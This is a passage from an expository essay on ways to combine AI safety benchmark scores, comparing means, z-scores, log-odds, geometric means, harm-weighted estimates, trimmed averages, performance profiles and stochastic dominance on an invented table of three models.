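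Fixed limits avoid this dependence on the other models. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes how BIG-bench, a large collection of language model tests, rescales scores: (raw − low) / (high − low), where low and high are fixed for each task. The low score could be what random guessing achieves, but the paper notes that a suitable high score can be harder to determine. For many safety benchmarks, the low score is also hard to set. A program that refuses everything gets 100% on a refusal benchmark and 0% on harmless requests, so neither result is a usable baseline for a model with no judgment.

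### Z-scores and reference models

A z-score measures how far a model is from the average of the models tested:

z = (s − m) / d,

where m is their mean score on the benchmark and d is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the mean. For lower-is-better measures, the evaluator reverses the sign. A z-score of 1 means one standard deviation better than average.

Averaging z-scores assumes that a difference of one standard deviation matters equally on every benchmark. On the invented table, it gives A 0.42, C −0.08 and B −0.34, much the same result as min–max rescaling. With many models, z-scores depend less than min–max scores on the single best and worst results, but a very unusual model still changes both the mean and the standard deviation. For comparisons over time, the OECD handbook uses the mean and standard deviation from a reference year.

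The choice of common scale doesn't always matter. *ScoringBench* (2026), which tests models that make predictions from tables of data, ranked those models both by average z-score and by average rank. The two methods agreed closely, with a mean correlation of about 0.97.

Some developers measure progress against chosen models instead of the whole group. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company compared versions of its first open-weight model on benchmarks in categories including safety. It calculated

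x = (s − f) / (h − f),

where f is the score of a lower reference, a model that the company wanted to match or beat, and h is the score of a stronger model that served as the current target. The lower reference gets 0, the upper one gets 1, and a model outside that range can score below 0 or above 1.

This scale is easy to interpret, because 0.5 means halfway to the target. But it assumes that closing half the gap is equally valuable on every benchmark. If the two references are close together, small differences in raw scores become very large. For example, with B and A as the lower and upper references, C's perfect score on plain harmful requests becomes (100 − 97) / (98 − 97) = 3.

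A worse problem arises if the upper reference scores below the lower one, which can happen on safety benchmarks even when the upper reference is the more capable model. With B as the lower reference and C as the upper one, A's score on harmless requests becomes (94 − 92) / (80 − 92) = −0.17. A answers more harmless requests than either reference but gets a negative score. Changing the references also changes the scale. Reflection AI replaced its upper reference as stronger models appeared, and warns that aggregates are directly comparable only with the same set of references. Its confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty in those references.

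Another method divides the improvement over a baseline score by that baseline score. In *1GC-7RC*, Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents seven machine learning problems and averaged (s − b) / b across them, where s is the agent's score and b is the score of a supplied baseline program. They used (b − s) / b when lower scores were better. A low baseline allows a much larger percentage improvement. The baseline accuracy was 34.3% on one image task and 80.6% on a task with tabular data, so perfect accuracy would count as a 192% improvement on the first and a 24% improvement on the second.

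Relative improvement also depends on whether an evaluator counts passes or failures. Model C resists 99% of jailbreaks and A resists 97%, so C's pass rate is 2% higher than A's in relative terms, but its failure rate is 67% lower (1% compared with 3%). An average that mixes the two measures would give some benchmarks far more influence than others.

### Log-odds

The log-odds of a pass rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Converting to log-odds undoes the σ function of item response theory, turning a 73% chance of passing into about 1 and a 95% chance into about 3. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where percentages can differ only slightly. A rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, more than the 0.41 added by a rise from 50% to 60%.

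There is a good statistical reason to put scores on a log-odds scale. In the Rasch model, a version of item response theory in which all items have the same discrimination, the log-odds of passing an item equal the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. If the Rasch model fits, one unit of ability changes the log-odds by the same amount everywhere on the scale. However, real judges may not produce the same scale. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared a hate speech scale built from language models' ratings with one built from humans' ratings. The two scales put comments in similar order (a correlation of 0.916) but placed some of the rating questions differently.

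Equal steps in ability can also prevent different amounts of harm. In log-odds, reducing a failure rate from 2% to 1% is the same improvement as reducing it from 40% to about 25%. Per 1,000 harmful requests, the first change prevents 10 failures and the second prevents about 150. In the invented table, averaging log-odds puts A ahead of B, by 2.61 to 2.38, because it gives more weight to A's small failure rates on most benchmarks and less to A's 40% failure rate.

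Model C has no finite average because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to both the number of passes and the number of failures on each benchmark. C's perfect 200 out of 200 then becomes 5.99, but a perfect 1,000 out of 1,000 would become 7.60, so the credit for a perfect score depends partly on the benchmark's length.

### The geometric mean

The geometric mean multiplies n scores and takes the nth root:

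G = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n).

The argument for using the geometric mean on benchmark results goes back to Fleming and Wallace's 1986 paper *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, which was about computer speed. People often divided a computer's running time on each program by a reference computer's time, then averaged the ratios. Fleming and Wallace showed that changing the reference computer can change the ranking when the ratios are averaged with an ordinary mean, but not when they are averaged with a geometric mean.

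An example from Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, shows both the problem and the limit of the solution.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 (seconds) | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Program 2 (seconds) | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total (seconds) | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Geometric mean (seconds) | 31.6 | 31.6 | 20.0 |

If Computer 1 is the reference, Computer 2's ratios are 10 and 0.1. Their arithmetic mean is 5.05, so Computer 2 looks about five times as slow. Making Computer 2 the reference gives Computer 1 the same two ratios, so Computer 1 then looks about five times as slow. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. In general, the geometric mean of a computer's ratios equals the geometric mean of its times divided by the geometric mean of the reference's times, so changing the reference divides every computer's result by the same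 number and leaves their order unchanged.

But Computer 1 takes nine times as long as Computer 2 to finish both programs. Smith called the geometric mean consistent but "consistently wrong", because the time users wait is the sum of the programs' times. He also applied the geometric mean to an example that Fleming and Wallace had used in their paper to show that raw times can be added, and found that it made the slowest of three processors look fastest. He proposed adding up the times first and then dividing the total by a reference.

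If a model fails in two ways, the total harm is the harm from the first kind of failure plus the harm from the second, so harm is more like total waiting time than a set of ratios. Failure rates also don't need a reference model, so the problem that Fleming and Wallace solved arises only if an evaluator divides the rates by those of a reference model.

The two kinds of mean disagree about the invented models:

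| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate (%) | 10.0 | 9.0 | 8.25 |
| Geometric mean of failure rates (%) | 6.6 | 8.4 | 0 |
| Geometric mean of pass rates (%) | 89.1 | 91.0 | 91.4 |

B fails less often than A on average, but A's failure rates have the lower geometric mean. In a geometric mean, equal proportional reductions count equally, so cutting failures from 2% to 1% counts as much as cutting them from 40% to 20%. A's low failure rates elsewhere therefore largely make up for its 40% on biological misuse. Taking the geometric mean of pass rates instead puts B ahead. An ordinary mean gives the same ranking with either rate, because a higher mean pass rate always goes with a lower mean failure rate.

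One possible argument for using the geometric mean of failure rates is that a benchmark's difficulty is arbitrary. If harder prompts multiplied every model's failure rate by the same factor, ranking the models by geometric mean would still put them in the same order. But high failure rates can't always increase by the same factor as low ones, because no model can fail more than 100% of items.

C's result shows a more basic problem. C passed all 200 plain harmful requests, so the product of its failure rates is zero. Its geometric mean is therefore also zero, whatever its results on the other seven benchmarks, even if it failed every test of prompt injection and biological misuse. If C had failed one of those 200 requests, its geometric mean would be 3.9%.

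When higher scores are better, a single zero pulls a geometric mean down to zero, the worst possible result. *When Agents Fail* (2026) uses a geometric mean in this way for its index of how well the software around an agent works with different models. The OECD recommends geometric means to builders of composites who want to limit how far strengths can make up for weaknesses, but this works only if higher scores are better. Domínguez-Torreiro similarly warns evaluators to reverse ranks, where 1 is best, before taking a geometric mean, because otherwise they will reward uneven performance.

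### Converting scores into risk

All of these methods adjust the numbers without asking how much harm a failure does. Safety engineers usually estimate risk as severity multiplied by likelihood, and Yu and colleagues propose doing the same with benchmarks. In its general form, the expected harm from a model is

H = N₁f₁h₁ + N₂f₂h₂ + … + Nₖfₖhₖ,

where N is the number of requests of one kind in a year, f is the model's failure rate on them and h is the average harm from one failure. If the estimates were good, the total would have a real unit, such as dollars or injuries, and adding across benchmarks would make sense.

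Yu and colleagues first calculate likelihood by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are. Their example combines refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, with frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Kind of request | Refused | Share of real requests | Unrefused, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
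| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The last column applies the paper's formula to its inputs. For the last two rows, the paper gives figures equivalent to 11,500 and 1,200 per million, which don't follow from the formula and put the two rows in the wrong order. The main point still holds with the corrected figures. The model refuses requests for sexual content slightly more often than requests for violence or extremism, but it would let through about six times as many requests for sexual content because people ask for it more often.

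The calculation still leaves out severity. In a second example, Yu and colleagues estimate the annual legal cost of copyright failures for a medium-sized service running GPT-4 Turbo. They multiply a failure rate of 0.6%, a roughly 1% frequency of relevant adversarial requests, a 0.2% chance of legal action, 3.6 million requests a year and an average penalty of $31,591. The product is about $14,000, which they round to the order of $10,000. With a very severe penalty of $2.9 million, it would be more than $1 million. They used the frequency of all jailbreak attempts because they had no separate estimate for those concerning copyright, so the result is too high if many concern something else.

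Multiplying by use can also change what a score measures. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on scenarios involving US teenagers and suicide attempts, with expert-based severity values of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 for four levels of need. They estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential-harm burden was about 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's, but they had assigned ChatGPT 59% of use and Claude 3%. Dividing each burden by its share of use reverses the order, giving about 270 units per percentage point of use for GPT-5.6 Sol and 400 for Sonnet 5. A public health official might want the total, while a parent choosing a chatbot would want the figure per conversation. Yu and colleagues caution that the burden doesn't estimate how many people come to harm.

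For any of this to work, an evaluator has to know how often people make each kind of request, whether the benchmark's items resemble those requests, how often a failure leads to harm and how bad that harm is. The harms also need a common unit, which has to cover the harm of refusing somebody who needed help. The frequency of each kind of request can also change depending on the model. If it became known that A answers 40% of requests about biological misuse, people who wanted such answers would have a reason to choose A.

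Most of these inputs are unknown. WildChat can show what its users asked for, but not what people will ask a new agent with access to their email. Few benchmarks record severity, and Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm to users. For biological misuse, the most important number is the chance that an answer contributes to a successful attack, and researchers can't estimate it by counting frequent accidents. An estimate that multiplies five uncertain numbers can be wrong by several orders of magnitude and still look precise.

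This is a strong objection to ranking models by a single estimate of H, but a weaker one to using the formula at all. An ordinary mean also assigns values to the unknowns, because it treats a percentage point of failure as adding the same expected harm on every benchmark. With the formula written out, an evaluator can calculate how large an unknown would have to be to change the decision. For example, A's failure rate is 6 percentage points lower than B's on jailbreaks and 31 points higher on biological misuse. If jailbreak attempts are 1,000 times as common as biological requests, then on these two benchmarks A does more expected harm than B whenever one biological failure is more than about 194 times as harmful as one jailbreak failure (0.06 × 1,000 / 0.31). An evaluator may be confident that the ratio is above or below 194 without having a good estimate of it.

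## Summarising the scores: averages, worst cases and performance profiles

Once the scores are on a common scale, an evaluator still has to summarise each model's row of results. The mean is the usual choice. Other summaries use different parts of the row, and each of the three models in the invented table comes first on at least one of these summaries.

Most of these summaries are calculated from a model's scores sorted from lowest to highest. Model A's scores are 60, 90, 92, 94, 94, 95, 97 and 98.

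| Summary | Calculation for eight scores | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all eight | 90.0 | 91.0 | 91.75 | C |
| Median | Average of the 4th and 5th | 94.0 | 90.5 | 92.0 | A |
| Interquartile mean (IQM) | Average of the 3rd to the 6th | 93.75 | 90.5 | 92.25 | A |
| Minimum | The lowest | 60 | 88 | 80 | B |
| Mean of the worst quarter | Average of the lowest two | 75.0 | 88.5 | 83.0 | B |
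| Optimality gap, target 95 (lower is better) | Average shortfall from 95 | 5.63 | 4.25 | 5.25 | B |

The optimality gap for a target T is

gap = (max(T − x₁, 0) + max(T − x₂, 0) + … + max(T − xₙ, 0)) / n.

A score above the target counts as a shortfall of zero, so it can't make up for a low score elsewhere. Model A falls short of the target of 95 by 35 points on biological misuse and by a total of 10 points on four other benchmarks, so its average shortfall across all eight benchmarks is 45 / 8, or about 5.63 points.

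Definitions of the IQM differ slightly. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) keeps every score from the first quartile to the third, including scores equal to either quartile. Model C has three scores of 86 and two of 99, so if quartiles are calculated in a common way, this definition would keep six of its scores instead of four and give an IQM of 92.33. The order of the models stays the same.

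### Why researchers adopted the interquartile mean

The IQM is an old statistic that became popular in machine learning through *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, rewarding good results. Chance plays a large part, so training twice with the same algorithm can produce programs with very different scores.

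Agarwal and colleagues studied Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games in which a program learns each game from two to three hours of play. Researchers rescale the score on each game so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. These scores have no fixed upper limit, so the mean is an unreliable measure of general skill. On a longer benchmark of 55 Atari games, two algorithms scored above 50 on the game *James Bond*. Such a score on one game adds about 0.9 to the mean, almost as much as reaching human level on every game.

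Researchers therefore often reported the median on Atari 100k. Extreme results don't distort the median, but it depends on only the one or two middle scores. A program could score zero on nearly half the games without changing the median.

To test how reliable the median was, Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games. They repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs to see what a researcher with less computing power would have reported. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs. The medians varied so much that a researcher would need about 50 to 100 runs to get a dependable one, far more than most research groups had the computing power for.

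They also tested whether each summary could detect a known improvement. They took two sets of runs from the same algorithm, raised every score in one set by a fixed percentage, and compared the two sets. The median needed about 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. The IQM needed far fewer runs because it averages half the data.

Another problem with the median was that its expected value changed with the number of runs. For an algorithm called SPR, it differed by 0.05 between experiments with three runs and experiments with 100, compared with 0.006 for the IQM.

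The IQM remains standard in this field. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses it on Atari 100k because a few easy games, such as *Breakout* and *Boxing*, would otherwise inflate the average.

Safety evaluators usually test a finished model instead of retraining it 100 times, so luck in training is part of the model they are judging. Their scores also rarely have the long upper tail that made the mean misleading on Atari. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so if most scores are around 90%, any outliers will be low, and on a safety benchmark those may be the most important results.

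### What trimming removes

Model A has the best IQM because the calculation discards its score on biological misuse. That score could be anything from 0 to 92 without changing A's IQM of 93.75. A developer judged by the IQM would gain nothing from raising the score from 60 to 90, even though that would prevent 60 of the 80 failures on that benchmark.

In its original use, the IQM pools the runs from every game and trims the pool so that a few unusual results don't decide the comparison. If an evaluator runs the biological misuse benchmark ten times and one run fails because of a network fault, trimming removes that run and leaves a good estimate of the model's usual score. But trimming across eight different benchmarks removes two kinds of behaviour from the judgment.

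Even on Atari, the IQM can remove whole games. Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that almost all of the five runs on some games, including *Private Eye* and *Seaquest*, were in the discarded bottom quarter, while almost all runs on others were in the discarded top quarter. Researchers who used the IQM therefore had less reason to work on the games where their programs did worst.

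Trimming unusual runs can also hide a real weakness. *SUN* (2026), a study of how programs explore unfamiliar environments, reports that one version of its method ranked second by IQM but fifth by median on one measure. That version had collapsed in some runs on the two hardest mazes, and the IQM excluded those runs. *R2R2* (2026) describes the same effect for a different training method, whose advantage over older methods was larger by mean than by IQM because much of it came from avoiding catastrophic runs. If a safety test goes badly in one run out of ten, the evaluator has to find out why before discarding that run.

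There are still good reasons to use robust averages. Low scores sometimes come from broken tests, as when OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's health results because of a misconfiguration. An evaluator with hundreds of results may not be able to check each one before publishing. Agarwal and colleagues also cite work by the statistician John Tukey showing that trimmed means are more precise than ordinary means when data contain occasional extreme values, though less precise for some data without heavy tails.

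These arguments are strongest when the results are interchangeable, such as repeated runs of one test or many similar coding tasks, but the eight columns of the invented table are not interchangeable. A sensible procedure is to check the runs that a robust average would discard, use that average within each benchmark, and keep every benchmark in the comparison.

Comparing a robust average with the mean can also reveal very low scores. The IQM is 3.75 points above the mean for A, but within half a point of it for B and C. The large gap shows that A has at least one very low score. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar gap across 20 models and ten kinds of risk. The mean score was 73.2% and the median was 82.2%, because some scores were much lower than the rest. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest average, 86.2%, but its scores had a standard deviation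 of 21.1 points across the ten risks.

### Judging a model by its worst results

At the other extreme, ranking models by their minimum score puts B first, because B never scores below 88, and A last, because of its low score on biological misuse. This method suits an evaluator who thinks that one serious weakness is enough to make a model dangerous.

However, the minimum reflects only a model's lowest score. If B's other seven scores all fell to 88, its minimum would stay the same. The minimum also compares scores from different benchmarks directly, so it depends heavily on their difficulty. If one benchmark is much harder than the rest, every model's lowest score will probably come from it, and the other benchmarks won't affect the ranking.

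In the invented table, A's minimum is its score on biological misuse, B's is on truthful answers and C's is on harmless requests answered. Ranking by the minimum therefore treats C's 20% over-refusal as worse than B's 12% of untruthful answers, and an evaluator may disagree. Across just the four benchmarks that reward refusing and resisting, the minimums are 60 for A, 90 for B and 98 for C, so C comes first.

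Chance has a particularly large effect on the minimum. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 90% on every benchmark, and each benchmark has 200 items. The measured scores will vary with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The lowest of eight such scores will average about 87%, and the lowest of 50 about 85%, so the model will tend to look worse merely because the evaluator ran more benchmarks.

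Agarwal and colleagues found the same bias in the other direction. The reported result for an algorithm called CURL was its highest score from ten evaluations during training. When they scored an older algorithm, DER, the same way, it did far better than that result.

Taking the minimum across benchmarks can miss a model's worst results, because each benchmark score is itself an average. A model whose lowest benchmark score is 88% may score much lower on one category of request. *aiXamine* (2026), a system for testing language models, measured the gap between each model's best and worst category within a test. The gap averaged 16.8 points in safety alignment tests and 23.9 points in privacy tests. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, the ranking of models changed between risk categories, so a single unsafe rate gave an incomplete comparison.

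The mean of the worst quarter of scores is less sensitive to one noisy result than the minimum. Agarwal and colleagues suggest it as a way to measure progress on the hardest tasks. B ranks first on this measure by 5.5 points, and one item on either of B's two worst benchmarks changes the result by only 0.25 points. But the choice of a quarter is arbitrary. The worst quarter is two scores with eight benchmarks but ten with 40, which is enough to dilute a single failure on biological misuse.

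The optimality gap uses every score below the target. It suits a situation in which an evaluator knows what is good enough and doesn't care much about further improvement. On Atari, Agarwal and colleagues set the target at human performance. For safety, nobody has an equally obvious target, and changing it can reverse the ranking:

| Target | Gap for A | Gap for B | Gap for C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
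| 90 | 3.75 | 0.38 | 2.75 | B |
| 95 | 5.63 | 4.25 | 5.25 | B |
| 97.5 | 7.56 | 6.50 | 6.50 | B and C |
| 100 | 10.00 | 9.00 | 8.25 | C |

With a target of 100, the gap is the average failure rate, so it gives the same ranking as the mean. With a lower target, C gets no extra credit for scoring 98 to 100 on half the benchmarks. If there is no good reason to choose a particular target, Agarwal and colleagues suggest plotting the gap for a range of targets.

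Using one target for every benchmark is also hard to justify, since 95% might be too lenient for biological misuse and too strict for sycophancy. Separate targets would help, but the gap would still be an average. The formula divides A's 35-point shortfall on biological misuse by eight, so it adds only about 4.4 points to A's gap. An evaluator who thinks no other result can make up for a failure on one benchmark needs a floor, which is a decision rule rather than an average.

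### Averages that penalise uneven scores

Some summaries are designed to reward both a high average and consistent results. Lim and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Scores of 1 and 10 have the same ordinary mean as two scores of 5.5, but their harmonic mean is 1.82 instead of 5.5.

Lim and colleagues divide the 26 games in Atari 100k into 13 where AI programs usually do badly compared with humans and 13 others. They calculate the ordinary mean for each group, then take the harmonic mean of the two results. They proposed this because the algorithm with the highest mean across all 26 games was the worst of those they compared on the first group. Its average on the second group was 21 times as high as on the first.

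The harmonic mean has much less effect when scores differ by less than a factor of two. In the invented table, it is 91.1 for C, 90.9 for B and 87.9 for A, which ranks them in the same order as the ordinary mean. It brings B closer to C but lowers A's score by only two points for the failure on biological misuse.

Another option is to subtract the standard deviation from the mean, but this can lower a model's result when the model improves. A model that scores 90 on all eight benchmarks has a standard deviation of zero, so its result is 90. If it improves to 100 on one benchmark and stays at 90 on the rest, its mean rises to 91.25 but its standard deviation rises to 3.3, so its result falls to 87.9.

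Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, recommend risk measures without this defect. One is the average amount by which scores fall below the mean, counting scores above the mean as zero. For the improved model this penalty is 1.1. Subtracting it from the mean gives 90.2, so the improvement still counts in the model's favour.

### Performance profiles

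All of these summaries reduce a row to one number, whereas a performance profile is a curve that keeps the whole distribution of results. *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* (Dolan and Moré, 2002) popularised the method for comparing solvers, which are programs that solve mathematical optimisation problems. *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) notes that other researchers had proposed similar graphs earlier, apparently without Dolan and Moré's knowledge.

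Dolan and Moré wanted to avoid two flaws in comparing solvers by average running time. A few very hard problems can dominate the average, and a solver that fails on a problem has no running time to include. Researchers who left out every problem that any solver had failed on also left out the most reliable solvers' successes on those problems.

Their method starts with the time t that a solver takes on each problem. Dividing it by the fastest time of any solver on that problem gives the ratio

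r = t / (fastest time).

The fastest solver has a ratio of 1, and a solver that takes three times as long has a ratio of 3. The profile is then

ρ(τ) = (number of problems with r ≤ τ) / (number of problems).

At τ = 1 the curve shows the share of problems on which the solver was fastest. As τ increases, the curve rises towards the share that the solver can solve at all, because a failure does not count as a success at any τ.

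On one set of problems, Dolan and Moré found that a solver called LOQO was fastest about 61% of the time. Another, SNOPT, was fastest less often but solved more than 90% of the problems when allowed over 40 times as long as the best solver took. Users who need speed and users who need reliability can use the same graph to choose different solvers.

An unusual result on one of n problems can change a solver's profile by at most 1/n at any point, so profiles based on several hundred problems are stable. But with eight safety benchmarks, one result can move the profile by 12.5 percentage points.

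### When removing a competitor changes the order

Dolan and Moré's ratios depend on which solver is fastest, so a profile also depends on which solvers are compared. Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, constructed an example with times for three solvers on five problems.

| | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
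| Problem 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Problem 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Problem 4 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Problem 5 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Share within twice the best time, all three solvers | 5/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Share within twice the best time, without Solver 1 | – | 5/5 | 3/5 |

At this threshold, Solver 3 looks better than Solver 2 when all three solvers are compared, but removing Solver 1 reverses their order, although neither has changed. Solver 1 was so fast on problems 3, 4 and 5 that Solver 2's times looked poor. On problems 4 and 5, Solver 2 was four times as fast as Solver 3, but both took more than twice as long as Solver 1, so the profile gave neither any credit.

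Gould and Scott first noticed this in real data from 207 problems. The solver mi35 looked like the worst of three when they considered running times up to five times the fastest. After they removed the leading solver, mi35 did better than the remaining competitor. They concluded that a profile can identify the best solver at a given threshold but can't necessarily rank the others. Fasano, Piermarini and Roma repeat the warning in *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026).

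Gould and Scott suggest repeatedly removing the best solver and redrawing the profiles until only two solvers remain. *Nested Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software* (Hekmati and Mirhajianmoghadam, 2018) averages the profiles from these rounds into a single graph. In the example, this method ranks Solver 2 above Solver 3. It reduces the leading solver's influence, but each curve still depends on the other solvers because the ratios depend on which competitors are in each round.

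The same thing happens in the invented table if an evaluator counts first places, which is what a ratio profile shows at τ = 1. B has no first places, but if A is removed, B has four and ties with C.

Ratios of failure rates can also be undefined. C failed none of the plain harmful requests, so calculating A's or B's ratio on that benchmark would mean dividing by zero.

People still use ratio profiles for leaderboards despite these weaknesses. AlgoPerf, a competition for algorithms that train neural networks, measures how quickly each entry reaches a target on several tasks and ranks the entries by the area under their profiles. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced AlgoPerf, acknowledges that adding or removing entries changes the profiles.

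AlgoPerf's results also show why its organisers avoided a simple average. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, calculated the average improvement in speed, treating each failure as if the entry had finished just after the time limit. One entry came third by this measure despite getting a valid result on only four of the eight tasks. This average penalised it only mildly for the four tasks it failed, whereas a profile would give it no credit for them.

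### Fixed thresholds and crossing curves

Agarwal and colleagues removed the dependence on competitors by using fixed thresholds. Their profile shows the share of all rescaled results above a given score. Adding or removing a competitor doesn't change the other curves, as long as the rescaling uses fixed reference points. For pass rates, an evaluator can use the original percentages and count every score that reaches the threshold.

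For the invented table, this gives the following profiles.

| Threshold | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 1/8 | 0/8 | 4/8 | C |
| 95 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 4/8 | C |
| 90 | 7/8 | 6/8 | 4/8 | A |
| 85 | 7/8 | 8/8 | 7/8 | B |
| 80 | 7/8 | 8/8 | 8/8 | B and C |
| 60 | 8/8 | 8/8 | 8/8 | All three |

The curves cross, so the ranking depends on the threshold. C is best for someone who wants as many near-perfect results as possible, A for someone who wants scores of at least 90, and B for someone who wants every score to reach 85. An evaluator who reports only one point on the curve therefore has to justify that threshold.

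In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in AlgoPerf when they relaxed the targets for its training tasks. With targets 12% easier, the Muon algorithm rose from sixth place to first, because it had narrowly missed several of the original ones. The entries' scores were more stable than their ranks.

A fixed-threshold profile also contains most of the summaries in this section. The mean is the area under the curve, and the median is the threshold at which the curve passes 50%. The minimum is the highest threshold that every result reaches. The optimality gap is the area above the curve and below 100%, from zero up to the target. The IQM is twice the part of the area under the curve that lies between the heights of 25% and 75%. The summaries differ on the invented models because they measure different parts of the same three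 curves.

A profile doesn't show which benchmark produced each result. A's curve stays at 7/8 between 61 and 90, but a reader can't tell whether the missing benchmark is biological misuse or sycophancy. So the evaluator needs to name the benchmarks on which each model falls below the important thresholds. The graph's scale can also hide low results. Lim and colleagues object that profiles for Atari cover such a wide range of scores that they emphasise the high ones and make differences among the low ones hard to see.

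### Stochastic dominance

If one model's profile is at least as high as another's at every threshold, and higher at one or more, the first model has first-order stochastic dominance over the second. Anyone who values higher scores and treats the benchmarks as interchangeable should then prefer the first model, without needing to choose a threshold or a type of average.

None of the three invented models dominates another in this sense, because every pair of curves crosses. Without the biological misuse benchmark, A would dominate B. Agarwal and colleagues say that dominance is rare in comparisons with many tasks, because the curves often cross several times.

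Second-order dominance can settle more comparisons because it also assumes that the evaluator is risk-averse, which here means that losing a point from a low score matters at least as much as losing one from a high score. To check for it, an evaluator takes each model's worst result, then the average of its worst two, then of its worst three, and so on. One model dominates another if its average is at least as high at every step and higher at one or more. Nitsure and colleagues call this average the tail value at risk, a term from finance.

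| Number of worst results averaged | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 88 | 80 |
| 2 | 75 | 88.5 | 83 |
| 3 | 80.67 | 89 | 84 |
| 4 | 84 | 89.25 | 84.5 |
| 5 | 86 | 89.6 | 87.2 |
| 6 | 87.5 | 89.83 | 89.17 |
| 7 | 88.86 | 90.14 | 90.57 |
| 8 | 90 | 91 | 91.75 |

A is below both other models in every row, so both B and C dominate it. Any risk-averse evaluator who treats the eight benchmarks alike should put A last, even though A has the highest median and IQM. This is a stronger argument against A than its low minimum, because it doesn't depend on choosing one summary. This comparison doesn't settle the choice between B and C, because B is ahead when the average includes six or fewer of the eight results and C is ahead when it includes seven or eight.

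Averaging log-odds, which put A ahead of B, is not risk-averse in this sense, because a gain on a score near 100% raises the average more than an equal gain on a score near 60%.

The result still depends on giving the benchmarks equal weight. An evaluator who cared mainly about over-refusal and cheating by agents could reasonably prefer A to C, since A does much better on both. Giving more weight to biological misuse would strengthen the case against A.

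Sometimes one model nearly dominates another, but their curves cross slightly. Nitsure and colleagues describe a way to measure how much the crossing matters. For first-order dominance, the evaluator sorts each model's scores from worst to best, pairs them by rank and squares the difference within each pair. The violation ratio is the share of the sum of these squares that comes from pairs where the nearly dominant model scores lower.

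B is 28 points ahead of A in the lowest pair, and A is between 1 and 5 points ahead in the other seven pairs. The ratio for B over A is 72 / 856, or 0.08, where 0 would mean that B dominates A completely. An evaluator has to decide how large a ratio to tolerate. Nitsure and colleagues found it hard to set one limit that gives a consistent ranking of many models, so they rank each model by its average ratio against all the others.

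They applied these methods to individual responses instead of whole benchmarks. Using 5,000 samples, they combined eight automatic quality measures into one score for each response and compared the distributions of scores for several language models. Flan-T5, an older model, ranked near last by dominance but sixth by mean win rate, which depends on how often a model beats its rivals and not on how badly it loses. Scoring each response also lets researchers examine the worst 1% of a model's responses, which eight benchmark scores can't show.

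This requires graded scores, which most safety benchmarks don't record. If a judge only passes or fails each response, the model with the higher pass rate always dominates.

Combining several measures into one number can also hide whether failures occur together. A model that leaks private data in one response and insults the user in another may need different safeguards from a model that does both in the same response. In *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024) extend the test to several measures at once, so that the comparison accounts for how the measures are related.

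## Combining rankings by voting rules

Averages and performance profiles need scores on a common scale. An evaluator can avoid that requirement by treating each benchmark as a voter and each model as a candidate. Each benchmark's scores are then used only to rank the models, and a voting rule combines the rankings. The study of such rules is called social choice theory. Rules that use only the rankings are called ordinal, while rules that use the sizes of the scores, such as the mean, are called cardinal.

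Min–max rescaling, z-scores and log-odds never change which model did better on a benchmark, so a rule that uses only rankings gives the same result with any of them. The evaluator only has to know whether higher or lower is better on each measure, and can then combine a failure rate, a mark out of 10 and a running time. Rankings may also carry over from one test to another better than scores do. *ONEBENCH to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which models' accuracy changed between test sets but their order stayed stable.

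The eight columns of the invented table contain only three different orders.

| Benchmarks | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections | C, A, B |
| Biological misuse | C, B, A |
| Truthful answers, sycophancy, agent runs, harmless requests | A, B, C |

### Pairwise majority

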